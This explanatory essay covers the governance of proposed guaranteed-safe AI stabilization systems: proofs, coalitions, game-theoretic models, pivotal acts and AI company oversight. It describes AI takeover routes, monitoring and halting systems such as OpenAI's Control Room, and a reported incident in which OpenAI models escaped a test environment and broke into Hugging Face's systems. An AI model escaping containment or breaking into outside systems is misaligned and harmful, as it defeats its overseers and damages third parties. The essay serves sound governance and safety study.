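# Who would authorize and operate a guaranteed-safe AI stabilization system

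## What is a guaranteed-safe stabilization system, and what would someone have to decide?

A guaranteed-safe AI stabilization system is a proposed AI that would help protect the world from catastrophes that other AI systems could cause. It is called "guaranteed-safe" because nobody would switch it on without a mathematical proof of its safety, which outsiders could check for themselves. Some researchers expect a dangerous period of years in which a company, a government or a small group could build or misuse an AI capable of irreversible harm. They want a trustworthy system to protect the world during that time, which is the "stabilization" in the name. Nobody has built one. The designs are in position papers, funding documents and forum posts, and the evidence on whether they could work comes mostly from much smaller software verification projects.

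Suppose a system issues a weekly plan for fixing software security holes in the power grids of 40 countries. Attackers could use those holes to black out a region, but a careless repair could also cause a blackout. The system therefore comes with a proof that its yearly chance of causing a major outage is below 1 in 10,000.

### The three parts, and what a proof establishes

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the approach and defined a guaranteed-safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

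The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs change the outside world. For the grid system, it would have to cover the physics of power flow, the control software before and after each repair, and the people in the control rooms. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, so they propose specifying a set of things a person might do and requiring the proof to hold for every one of them. This makes the system more cautious, because a longer list of possible human mistakes leaves fewer plans that can pass.

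The safety specification sets out which outcomes are unacceptable and how improbable they must be. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, a programme thesis for the UK's public research funder ARIA, gives a sample with the same figure as the invented example. In words, it reads:

P(someone comes to harm with the AI acting, and would not have come to harm had it done nothing) < 10⁻⁴

The bound counts only harm beyond what would have happened if the system had done nothing. If attackers cause a blackout through a security hole that the system had not closed, the blackout does not count against the bound, because it would have happened anyway. A specification of this form would therefore give the 40 countries a promise about the harm the system causes, but not about the harm it fails to prevent.

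The verifier provides the guarantee, in the strongest case by checking a formal proof. Finding the proof may take an enormous search by an AI that nobody trusts, but a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it mechanically. Governments that distrust one another could each run the same checker on the same proof. Dalrymple and colleagues count this among the main attractions of the approach and compare it to the inspections that made nuclear treaties possible. They also contrast it with testing, which can reveal faults but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release.

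A successful proof establishes an upper limit on the probability of a specified harm, provided the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple formula for the effect of model error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Take each week of the grid system as one step, and suppose the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong in any given week. Over 52 weeks, 0.999⁵² is about 0.95. The countries could be sure of only a 95% chance of a year without an outage caused by the system, although the certificate on its own seemed to offer 99.99%. The true figure might be better, since a wrong model does not always lead to a blackout, but nobody could prove it. To keep the model's own contribution below 1 in 10,000 a year, its weekly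 chance of error would have to be under about 1 in 520,000, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure a number that small for a system that includes people.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets others inspect them. This is a fair reply to advocates of testing, but it doesn't shrink the missing 5%. Their practical remedies help more. Monitors can compare incoming data with the model's predictions while the system runs, and a simpler backup can take over when the two diverge. The operator can also deploy the system for a fixed term, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

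### Why anyone would want such a system

The case for building a guaranteed-safe stabilization system starts from the idea of an acute risk period. Raemon's short glossary entry *Acute Risk Period* (2022) defines it as the part of human history in which it is possible to destroy all of civilization, whether by nuclear war or by AI. In the debate over stabilization systems, the term refers more narrowly to the time during which someone could build or misuse AI that causes an irrecoverable catastrophe. Dalrymple's essay *AI Neorealism* lists several routes to such a catastrophe. People could use AI to seize the world permanently, or an AI could do so for itself. AI systems could buy up the means of production through a long series of transactions that each seem innocent, or persuade humans to adopt their goals. Militaries with AI could also end up in a contest where striking first looks safest.

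The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2017), a nonprofit in Berkeley, argued for ending this period of acute risk before anything else. It reasoned that humanity does not yet know what a good long-term future looks like, and that people who make irreversible decisions about it in a hurry will probably get them wrong. They need a stable period in which to think, which they cannot have while a catastrophe might arrive in any given year. MIRI expected that ending the acute risk would require a technology that only advanced AI could deliver in time.

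The same argument favours a limited system. MIRI argued that the system should have only the capabilities it needs for the job, because each additional one makes it harder to align with human intentions. Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, described a stop-gap in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022) that would hold off catastrophe while people work out the deeper philosophical questions. A stop-gap can work with a partial specification. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), report Dalrymple's analogy that a person who understands nothing about music can still protect their hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels.

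It is less clear how long a partial specification would stay good enough. The 2022 post suggested a time limit of some decades on the top-level system, whereas Kolly and Segerie give a week as their example. They add that Dalrymple was optimistic about specifications that would keep people safe for a few weeks, but that relying on one for decades could be risky. A weekly limit makes the system much safer, but whoever renews it has to make many more decisions.

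Proposed uses range from hardening power grids and water supplies to keeping unauthorised programs off the world's data centres, which could stop dangerous AI projects before they start. The invented grid system is at the mild end. At the other end, the operator could shut down someone else's research, so choosing who makes the decisions also means choosing who has power over rivals.

Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* argues that stabilization does not require one dominant system, because many bounded AI systems could together make catastrophic goals impossible to achieve. Drexler concedes that this may take a degree of human coordination that is hard to reach, and the approach would shift some of the work from engineers to diplomats.

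### How far verification has come by 2026

Engineers can already prove strong properties of small pieces of software. The second version of *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) cites a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Verified components in that programme, such as the seL4 microkernel (the small core of an operating system), withstood sustained simulated attacks on real machines, including a manned helicopter. The difficulty was always that the labour of proof grew steeply with the size of the program.

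AI agents are taking over much of that work. *AxDafny* (2026) describes agents that write a program together with its proof, then fix the errors the verifier reports until the result passes. The method works well for showing that a program computes the right answer, but getting the verified program to run within limits on computing resources remained a challenge. A correct repair is of little use to a grid controller if it runs too slowly.

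Whole projects are harder to write and prove correct than single programs. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 43 real software repositories in the proof language Lean and asked AI agents to write the code and prove that it met all 2,705 of its specifications. The best agent fully solved 27 of the 43 and proved none of the specifications in the hardest. Ten repositories went unsolved by every agent, even when the researchers supplied working code and asked only for the proofs. The agents failed mostly on properties that depend on many modules at once, such as the consistency of a protocol. A grid on which forty countries' software must work together would have many such properties.

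Agents are improving fast, so a score from August 2026 may soon look low, but another finding from the same work will probably last longer. Ye and colleagues had reviewed every specification by hand, yet their audit still found several errors that the reviewers had missed. The audit let agents submit formal proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong. Better proof search does not fix a mistaken requirement, because a valid proof would show only that the code meets the requirement as written.

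Physical systems add a further difficulty. Ammann warns that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable, and puts more hope in learned certificates, compact mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. The near-term targets are therefore modest. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple names a verified firewall for internet connections to infrastructure such as power grids and water systems as the leading candidate for a first demonstration. Such a firewall would guard only one connection, and no system with the scope of the invented example exists, let alone one that could end the acute risk period.

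### What the proof leaves open

Even if the engineers succeeded and all 40 governments checked the certificate, those governments would still have to settle most of their disagreements.

Someone had to choose the limit of 1 in 10,000, and whether it applies to all 40 countries together or to each one separately. A stricter limit slows repairs and leaves holes open longer, so a country under attack will want a looser one than a country with a fragile grid and no enemies. If each country has its own allowance, the chance that at least one of them suffers an outage could be as high as 1 in 250. Dalrymple and colleagues hold that such criteria should ideally be settled by collective deliberation. Kolly and Segerie ask whether the participants would be countries, religions, companies or people not yet born, and how much weight each would get. Three years later, Ammann still lists the legitimacy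 of these choices as an open problem. Dalrymple's own thesis acknowledges the danger that a recipe for making AI provably obey arbitrary specifications works whether or not the people affected had any say in them.

Then a forty-first country applies to join. If its grid shares cables with its neighbours' grids, the world model changes and the old proof no longer covers the system. Engineers can redo the proof, but they can't settle whether existing members may keep out a rival, or whether the newcomer should trust an operator who will hold a list of every unrepaired vulnerability in its grid, which would be as useful to an attacker as to a defender.

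Halting the system is no simpler, because switching off a safety-critical controller can itself be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car in motion. Similarly, a grid with half of its repairs in place may be worse off than one with none. A backup can bring the system to a safe state, but someone must still decide who may call for it, and whether one alarmed government may do so on behalf of thirty-nine others that are not alarmed.

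Last, the operator may go bankrupt, lose a war or come under new management. The proof covers the system and its environment, so it stays valid if the operator changes. Someone must then have the legal right to take over and access to the hardware, the model weights (the numbers that make up the trained AI) and the cryptographic keys. Spare copies make both rescue and theft easier. After some years, the 40 countries may have dismissed their own repair teams, so even a few weeks without the system could be harmful.

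### Five powers and three tests

These disputes concern five powers, and different bodies could hold each of them.

| Power | What its holder decides | In the power-grid example |
|---|---|---|
| To specify | Which outcomes are unacceptable, and how improbable they must be | Defines "major outage" and sets 1 in 10,000 |
| To authorize | Whether deployment may go ahead, and where | Approves the launch and admits a forty-first country |
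| To operate | How the system runs from day to day, with custody of hardware, weights and keys | Runs the computers and sends out the weekly plans |
| To stop | When to halt, and how to reach a safe state | Suspends repairs and calls in the backup |
| To replace | Who takes over from an authorizer or operator that fails or loses its mandate | Transfers weights and keys to a new operator |

Drexler proposes a similar division among AI systems, in which some propose plans, others help select them, and others act or monitor. Dividing the powers among people helps keep the operator in check. An operator who also writes the specification can relax the bound when repairs are running late. If only the operator can stop the system, the operator answers to nobody once it is running. If the authorizer can't replace the operator, it can only threaten to halt everything, and the operator may not take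 that threat seriously because a halt would hurt all 40 countries.

Any candidate for these powers must meet three tests, including accountability and succession. Accountability is the duty to explain decisions to someone who can impose consequences for them. An operator that publishes a thorough report after a blackout is open, but it isn't accountable if its readers can neither fine nor dismiss it. Succession means the rules for who takes over authority and physical control when the authorizer or operator changes, fails or dissolves. A treaty that names a new operator but lets the old one keep the keys transfers authority without transferring physical control.

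A veto lets one party block a decision alone, and its effect depends on which decision it covers. If each of the 40 countries can block the launch, at worst the system never starts. If each can block any weekly plan and objects to 1 in 1,000, the system will lose about two plans a year, perhaps during an attack. A veto over changes to the specification would be used far less often. It would protect the one number on which the whole proof depends, but it would also let a single country keep that number in force if it were wrong.

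## Who did the proposal's author expect to decide?

David Dalrymple expected the most powerful decision-makers in AI to form a coalition, bargain over what the system should do, and put its deployment to a weighted vote. He developed this procedure between 2022 and 2024 in forum posts, notes for an explainer that others wrote, and his first thesis for ARIA. Nobody has tried it, so the only evidence is these texts and a small mathematical model of whether rivals would join.

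### A coalition strong enough to act

In *AI Neorealism*, Dalrymple proposed judging any AI strategy by whether it is a strong Pareto improvement for an implementation-adequate coalition. This means that the strategy makes every member of the coalition better off than they would be by default, and that the coalition is large enough to carry it out. He took "large enough" to mean roughly a weighted majority of the decision-makers who matter strategically.

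Suppose there are five such decision-makers, weighted by computing power, with shares of 35%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 10%. The two largest together hold 60%, so a strategy that benefits both would pass the test even if it harmed the other three and countries with no large data centres. Weighting by population would produce a different coalition. Dalrymple did not specify the measure, but since he wanted a group that could act, the natural reading is something close to computing power or state power.

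Members judge the strategy by what their own preferences would be if they were well informed. They don't have to become more generous, but they all have to understand that even the winner of an AI race might not survive it. Dalrymple thought many of the relevant people already believed this. He was optimistic about negotiations once someone had proposed a good strategy, and he thought any strategy that failed his test would need unrealistic political victories.

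This is a sensible test of feasibility, because a plan that the owners of the largest data centres reject won't stop any of them from building dangerous AI. The test doesn't address whether those owners have any right to decide for everybody else.

### From stated wishes to a vote

Writing as davidad in 2022, Dalrymple described the Open Agency Architecture, a design for how such a group could turn its members' wishes into a running system. It starts with an agenda-setting system that helps the stakeholders' representatives agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation.

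AI services called elicitors then help each stakeholder express their wishes in the formal language of the world model. Some elicitors search for futures that satisfy everything a stakeholder has asked for but that the stakeholder would still hate. In the power-grid example, a government might ask for no outages in hospitals, and an elicitor might return a plan that protects the hospitals by cutting off all the homes around them. The government would then add a requirement about homes. Stakeholders don't have to agree about the facts. A version-control system, like the software programmers use to track changes, records which parts of the world model each stakeholder has reviewed, where they defer to one another, and where they have agreed to disagree.

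Next, an AI searches for policies (complete strategies for the system) under different weightings of these wishes. A bargaining solver calculates how good each policy would be for each stakeholder and picks a Pareto-optimal compromise, meaning that no alternative would help one stakeholder without hurting another. Usually many policies meet this condition, some with faster repairs than others, and the solver must choose among them.

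Finally, each stakeholder receives reports on the proposed policy and on what is expected to happen without it. The stakeholders decide whether the compromise is ready to deploy, by weighted majority vote or by another rule that a weighted majority prefers.

The weights have to be set before the first vote, because stakeholders need them even to choose a different voting rule. Whoever sets them decides much of the outcome in advance. A minority could also approve deployment. If only the coalition's members vote, a coalition with 60% of the total weight that votes 60 to 40 would deploy with the support of 36% of the total weight.

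Members of the minority have no veto. The bargaining step should protect them to some extent, since standard bargaining solutions leave each party at least as well off as it would be without a deal. But a country that disputes the solver's estimate of its losses, and then loses the vote, has no further appeal. Dalrymple also did not name an operator. He suggested that the founding coalition might set how long the deployed policy runs, but did not say who would hold the hardware and the keys during that time.

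In March 2024 Dalrymple added a note that his ARIA thesis had made the draft largely outdated. The thesis kept a looser form of the vote. Dalrymple wanted social scientists to develop ways for diverse groups of stakeholders to deliberate about acceptable risks, suggest bargaining solutions and make go/no-go decisions about any new deployment. He left the voting rule for the social scientists to work out.

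### Apollo, the space station and a deadline of 2029

An annex to Kolly and Segerie's explainer, much of it written by Dalrymple, covers who would build the system. He guessed that the necessary techniques would draw on the strengths of different AI companies, so he favoured a programme like Apollo or the International Space Station, in which many companies or countries take part. He thought a plan that depends on tuning a single AI model would more naturally turn into a Manhattan Project.

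The comparison establishes who would build the system but not who would make decisions about it. NASA, an agency of one government, ran Apollo and hired companies to make the parts. The space station belongs to a partnership of states, each of which keeps legal control over the modules it supplied. Both projects spread the work widely, but a rival of the United States could reasonably accept the space station's arrangement and refuse Apollo's.

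The annex also contains a roadmap in four stages:

| Stage | Planned date | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Early research projects | Third quarter of 2023 | Academic researchers |
| First projects inside AI companies | Fourth quarter of 2023 | Interested companies |
| A formal arrangement to increase investment together | Late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028 | The leading companies |
| An international consortium to build the system | By 2029, with talks from 2024 | Not specified |

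Dalrymple considered the companies' joint commitment the critical step. He thought securing it would take a public position paper with famous signatories, introductions to the chief executives, and a detailed bargaining mechanism. The 2029 deadline was meant to keep people who want AI to advance quickly from seeing the plan as a slowdown. Kolly and Segerie were less sure that anyone could avoid that impression. They expected the major companies to have to stop developing ever larger models for at least a year.

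On this schedule, the heads of a few companies would commit themselves before any consortium existed. One of the two later reviewed the roadmap and found it roughly on track politically but not technically. The position paper existed, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had joined the ARIA programme as scientific director, but most of the small prototypes from the first stage had not been built. The review also called international coordination an even bigger bottleneck than expected.

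Dalrymple's thesis included early steps towards a consortium, such as joint workshops and working groups with other countries. He was exploring these mainly with countries whose citizens the UK exempts from security vetting for sensitive research. That list includes the United States and Japan but not China, so a consortium that grew out of these contacts would have started without one of the two main rivals.

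### Would rivals have a reason to join?

In an appendix to the thesis, Dalrymple modelled the choice facing two rivals, who could be companies or governments. Each can either race using mainstream AI or commit to safe design, which means using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees until the acute risk period is over.

An accident that leaves both players with nothing has a 50% chance of happening if the winner used mainstream AI and a 0.6% chance if the winner used a safe design. A player who races with mainstream AI against a safe opponent wins 95% of the time, and two players who make the same choice are equally likely to win. If there is no accident, winning with mainstream AI is worth 1 and losing to such a winner is worth 0.1. If both race, each player's expected payoff is the average of 1 and 0.1, halved because of the accident risk, or about 0.28.

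Safe design costs money while it lasts. Dalrymple captures the cost in a number α, the share of mainstream AI's value that safe design would still deliver:

α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

Here T is the number of years needed to end the acute risk period, and α₀ is the fraction of normal returns that safe AI earns during those years. The factor γ discounts later income by 5.33% a year, the US central bank's interest rate when he wrote. If T is 10 and α₀ is 0.2, then α is about 0.68, because safe design keeps all the income after the tenth year, which makes up 59% of the total discounted value, and a fifth of the remaining 41%.

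With the other parameters at Dalrymple's values, the type of game depends on α. Below about 0.28 it is a deadlock, in which both players prefer mutual racing to mutual safety and so have no reason to agree to be safe. Between 0.28 and 0.51 it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both prefer mutual safety to mutual racing, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. Above 0.51 it is a stag hunt, in which a player who expects the other to choose safety does best by choosing it too.

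Dalrymple plotted three combinations of T and α₀. The payoffs to one player work out as follows:

| Point in the thesis | Years and returns | α | Both choose safety | Racing against a safe rival | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception in 2024 | 30 years, 3% | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.28 | Deadlock |
| Perception after a successful programme | 13 years, 6% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.28 | Stag hunt |
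| Reality after a successful programme | 10 years, 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.28 | Stag hunt |

The appendix gives 16.9% instead of 20% for the last point, which makes little difference. Dalrymple hoped that a successful research programme would move the players' beliefs from the first row to the second, and that the truth would turn out to be even better than the second row.

The timeline affects the game far more than safe AI's earnings do. At 13 years, the game would just about be a stag hunt even if safe AI earned nothing in the meantime. Dalrymple's stated targets were less than 15 years and more than 5% of unconstrained AI's value, but a plan that only just met both would leave α at 0.49, which is still a prisoner's dilemma. At 15 years, safe AI would have to earn about 9% of that value to make the game a stag hunt.

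Even in a stag hunt, both players may race, because a player who expects the other to race does best by racing too. Choosing safety while the other races is worth less than 0.1 in every row of the table. At ten years and 20%, a player should therefore choose safety only if it thinks its rival is more than 55% likely to do the same. At 13 years and 6%, it would need to be 87% sure. I doubt many governments are that sure of a rival's restraint in any military field.

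As the technical part of his remedy, Dalrymple proposed that rivals use his programme's tools to check one another's proofs. This would help with the systems a rival declares, but not with a secret data centre.

The model also assumes an answer to the governance question. Dalrymple assumed that a safe design would be multilateral, so that the loser of a race between safe designs keeps at least 99% of what the winner gets. If the loser kept only 10%, as in an ordinary race, the payoff from mutual safety at ten years and 20% would fall from 0.67 to 0.37. Racing against a safe rival would still bring 0.48, so the players would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. To preserve the stag hunt, the loser would have to keep at least 46% of the winner's value, or 86% at 13 years and 6%. Rivals would therefore have no reason to join a coalition until they knew who would control the system and how its benefits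 would be shared.

### Who counts as a stakeholder?

Both players in the model are strong enough to win the race, unlike most of the people who would live under a stabilization system. A weighted majority of powerful decision-makers could approve the system without asking those people. Kolly and Segerie recognized this problem and asked who the stakeholders would be, how much weight each would get, how they would be represented, and how anyone would evaluate their gains and losses in each scenario.

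Kolly and Segerie give "nanobots everywhere or a very persuasive chatbot" as examples of what stakeholders might choose between in the vote. A person could badly want to avoid a catastrophe and still object to either option.

Dalrymple replied in the annex that adopting the architecture is not enough, and that someone must also say something substantive about who gets a lot of bargaining power. He mentioned as possibilities citizens' assemblies and elected representatives. He saw a political advantage in this, because supporters could then present regulation as a matter of fairness and public benefit as well as safety.

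The reply is candid, but it leaves the hardest part to politics. An elected parliament represents one country, while a citizens' assembly, whose members are usually chosen by lot, could draw on many. But the assembly would work only if the coalition's members convened it, gave its decisions weight and obeyed them, which would mean giving up some of their own gains. Dalrymple's parameters allow a rough estimate of how much they could give up. At ten years and 20%, the two players could hand about a quarter of their payoff from mutual safety to everyone else before racing became the better choice. At 13 years and 6%, that share falls to about 6%.

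Outsiders would still gain a great deal just from avoiding a catastrophe. Dalrymple also wanted the specification to include a minimum of good outcomes, such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living. Many people might accept that minimum without having bargained for it. But the coalition would have set it, and the same weighted majority could lower it when the policy next came up for approval.

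### What became of the coalition by 2026

By 2026 Dalrymple no longer expected the coalition to form. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said he had based all his work from 2022 to 2025 on the premise that researchers would develop a safe method and that international coordination would then ensure that everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous used it or an equivalent.

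He now considers this politically infeasible, chiefly because of China's effort to end its dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make the most advanced chips. In the same episode he called that effort a Manhattan Project. He argued that it would ruin the game theory even if it failed, as long as China's leaders had reason to believe it would succeed.

Dalrymple's other reason closely fits his 2024 model. He said that coordination would be very easy if everyone believed the risk of catastrophe was 50% or more, but that they don't believe this, and that the risk has been falling since about 2024. The model assumed a risk of exactly 50%. At ten years and 20%, its stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma again if the players estimate the risk of an accident at less than about a third. If they estimate it at 5%, the payoff for racing against a safe rival would be 0.94, compared with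 0.67 for mutual safety. Dalrymple's own estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe had fallen from above 70% in 2022 to under 5%.

He still thinks the United States and China could agree to restrict misuse, for instance by keeping dangerous capabilities behind filters instead of releasing models openly. But he now hopes for a coalition of AI systems rather than countries. He imagines trustworthy systems proving things to each other and working together against rogue ones, ideally with between five and thirty-one centres of power. It is no clearer who would admit members to this coalition than it was for the coalition of countries.

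The ARIA programme reached a similar judgement about international agreement, in more measured terms. Dalrymple had handed the programme over to Nora Ammann by the end of April 2026, as ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) records. In November 2025, he had told ARIA that the speed of AI progress was a reason for the programme's change of direction. In the thesis of May 2026, Ammann added a political reason: timely international consensus on putting powerful AI behind verified safeguards had become less likely. The programme therefore turned to making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity, where a water company, for example, can install a verified firewall without waiting for a coalition's vote.

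## Could a single AI company authorize and run it?

An AI company could probably build and run a stabilization system sooner than any other candidate. But most of the people affected would have no say in what it did, and the bodies that can overrule its managers are small and largely untested. The case for letting a company act alone comes from forum essays, while the evidence on accountability, succession and vetoes comes from how companies have behaved, including during a 2026 episode when they held discoveries that mattered to every country.

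### Why a company might act first

The leading AI companies have the most capable models, the staff who understand them, and the computing power for a huge search for proofs. They also learn about new capabilities before anyone else. In a joint statement of December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet.

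A company can also decide quickly. If attackers began exploiting security flaws in the 40 countries' power grids on a Friday evening, a chief executive could approve an emergency deployment that night, while the governments were still arranging a call.

At least in public, the companies ask governments to lead. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to quickly establish democratic governance of the most advanced AI. A company would be more likely to act alone in an emergency, if its managers believed no legitimate body could act in time. People have argued for years about this kind of "pivotal act", a single decisive action by a small group that removes the danger of anyone else building catastrophic AI.

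### The argument over a pivotal act

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that humanity can't simply decide not to build dangerous AI, because the chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. He guessed that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If the strongest developers held back, that would only delay the danger until weaker ones caught up. He concluded that while only one or a few groups have an AI this powerful, one of them must perform a "pivotal act," using the AI to stop the rest.

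Yudkowsky's usual example was an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the processors used to train AI. He offered it to indicate how much power the task would take, not as a plan. He also thought any AI weak enough to be safe without further work would be too weak for the task. A guaranteed-safe system is an attempt to solve this problem by proving that a powerful AI is safe.

A proof would not answer the objections that AI researcher Andrew Critch raised in his reply, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He argued that the harm starts long before the act. If a company plans to shut down its competitors by force, they have reason to treat it as a threat and race harder. Inside the company, the plan attracts people who are comfortable using force unilaterally and makes it harder for colleagues to trust one another.

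Critch also pointed out that even if the world needs someone to stop dangerous AI projects, it doesn't have to be the company that builds the first powerful AI. That company could show governments how dangerous the technology is, help develop enforcement tools, and leave their use to institutions with legitimate authority. Critch later distinguished a pivotal outcome from a pivotal act, since many people working through an open process might achieve the same outcome.

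Yudkowsky and Critch disagree mainly about time and governments. If the leading company is only months ahead and governments are slow, Critch's process may finish too late. Dalrymple's loss of faith in an international coalition partly supports Yudkowsky's pessimism. But Dalrymple's model of the race supports Critch's warning. In that model, rivals hold back only if the loser keeps a large share of the gains, and a company planning a pivotal act gives them little reason to expect such a share. By 2023, Yudkowsky had turned to governments, calling in *Time* magazine for a worldwide halt to advanced AI training that states would enforce.

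OpenAI's charter contains one promise that could reassure a rival. If a safety-conscious project comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start assisting it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, asked the company to confirm that this promise still holds and to describe how it has prepared to keep it. If OpenAI hasn't prepared, a rival would be unwise to rely on the promise.

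### Who can overrule the managers?

OpenAI has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025, so its directors may weigh a public mission against profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints those directors and can remove them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this structure in return for 20 concessions. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain, requires directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security.

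Management makes the ordinary decisions about deployment. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. The committee, which now belongs to the foundation, can require further safeguards or halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court in 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a delay and met no resistance.

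The committee can therefore veto releases in practice, but it has little independence. All its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of any staff dedicated to oversight. Kolter was also the only foundation director who did not sit on the company's board, so to remove the company's directors, the foundation's directors would mostly have had to remove themselves. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to name a second director who would serve only the foundation, but after ten months it had not done so.

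OpenAI's board had already found that the formal power to dismiss a chief executive can be weak in practice. In November 2023, four of its six members removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many also stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

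The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their powers and had dismissed the chief executive because trust had broken down, not because of concern about product safety. The crisis therefore did not test a safety veto, but it is a warning for anyone who would have to replace the operator of a stabilization system. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, but they could not replace a workforce that could find jobs elsewhere. Forty governments that depended on a company's engineers for weekly repairs would be in much the same position.

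Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but with a different check on its board. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of people with no financial stake in the company who elect some of its directors and would eventually elect a majority. The trustees choose their own successors. They do not approve individual models, so they would have to influence a deployment through the directors they elect.

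A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, so the investors whose interests the Trust is meant to balance could weaken it. The required majority rises as the Trust gains power, but the 2023 description gave no figures. Outsiders cannot enforce the arrangement, because Anthropic assigned that right to the company itself and to large, long-standing groups of stockholders.

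### Pauses, safety cases and a 35-second halt

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 AI agents took part. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the warnings that preceded the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that OpenAI did not need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed the tests. After the attack, OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in.

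OpenAI then paused some of its own work twice. On 18 August it announced that it had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). The run restarted ten days later. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that this training now runs without a live internet connection.

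The company also built a central off switch. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks the AI workloads in its research and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works. Monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, they either raise an alert or pause the job themselves by sending its identification number to Control Room. The system then denies the job's next request for computing. The delay can reach 35 seconds because the system stores permissions briefly before checking them again.

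OpenAI's monitors and staff can therefore trigger a halt, but a foreign government could only ask them to do so. Even inside the company, someone must first see a reason to halt, which took far longer than 35 seconds in July.

Control Room also blocks output if it fails or if someone tampers with it. This is sensible for a research model, which does no harm while idle, but not for a system halfway through repairing a power grid.

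OpenAI has introduced safety cases as well. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. In its example, a developer has to argue that the yearly chance of an event killing at least 1,000 people is below 1 in 10 million. A proof about a guaranteed-safe system could serve as evidence in such a case, but the developer would also have to argue that the world model was accurate.

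Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer writes a safety case, an independent party typically reviews it, and a board or regulator then decides. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and again before release. But in September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

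Competitors also influence the limits a company sets for itself. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported in 2025 that OpenAI might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. During the August pause, the pressure came from Anthropic, which kept going. Anthropic argued that its own safeguards were strong enough and that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A competitor offering faster repairs could put the operator of the grid system under the same pressure.

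### What state law requires

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for the largest AI developers. According to TensorFeed, California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describe the two newer laws.

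| State | In force from | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York | January 2027 | Register, publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

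None of these laws requires a company to get permission before deploying a model, provided it has published its framework and met its other duties. Drug manufacturers, by contrast, need a regulator's approval before they can sell a new medicine. New York's legislature came closer to such a requirement in 2025, when it passed a bill that would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

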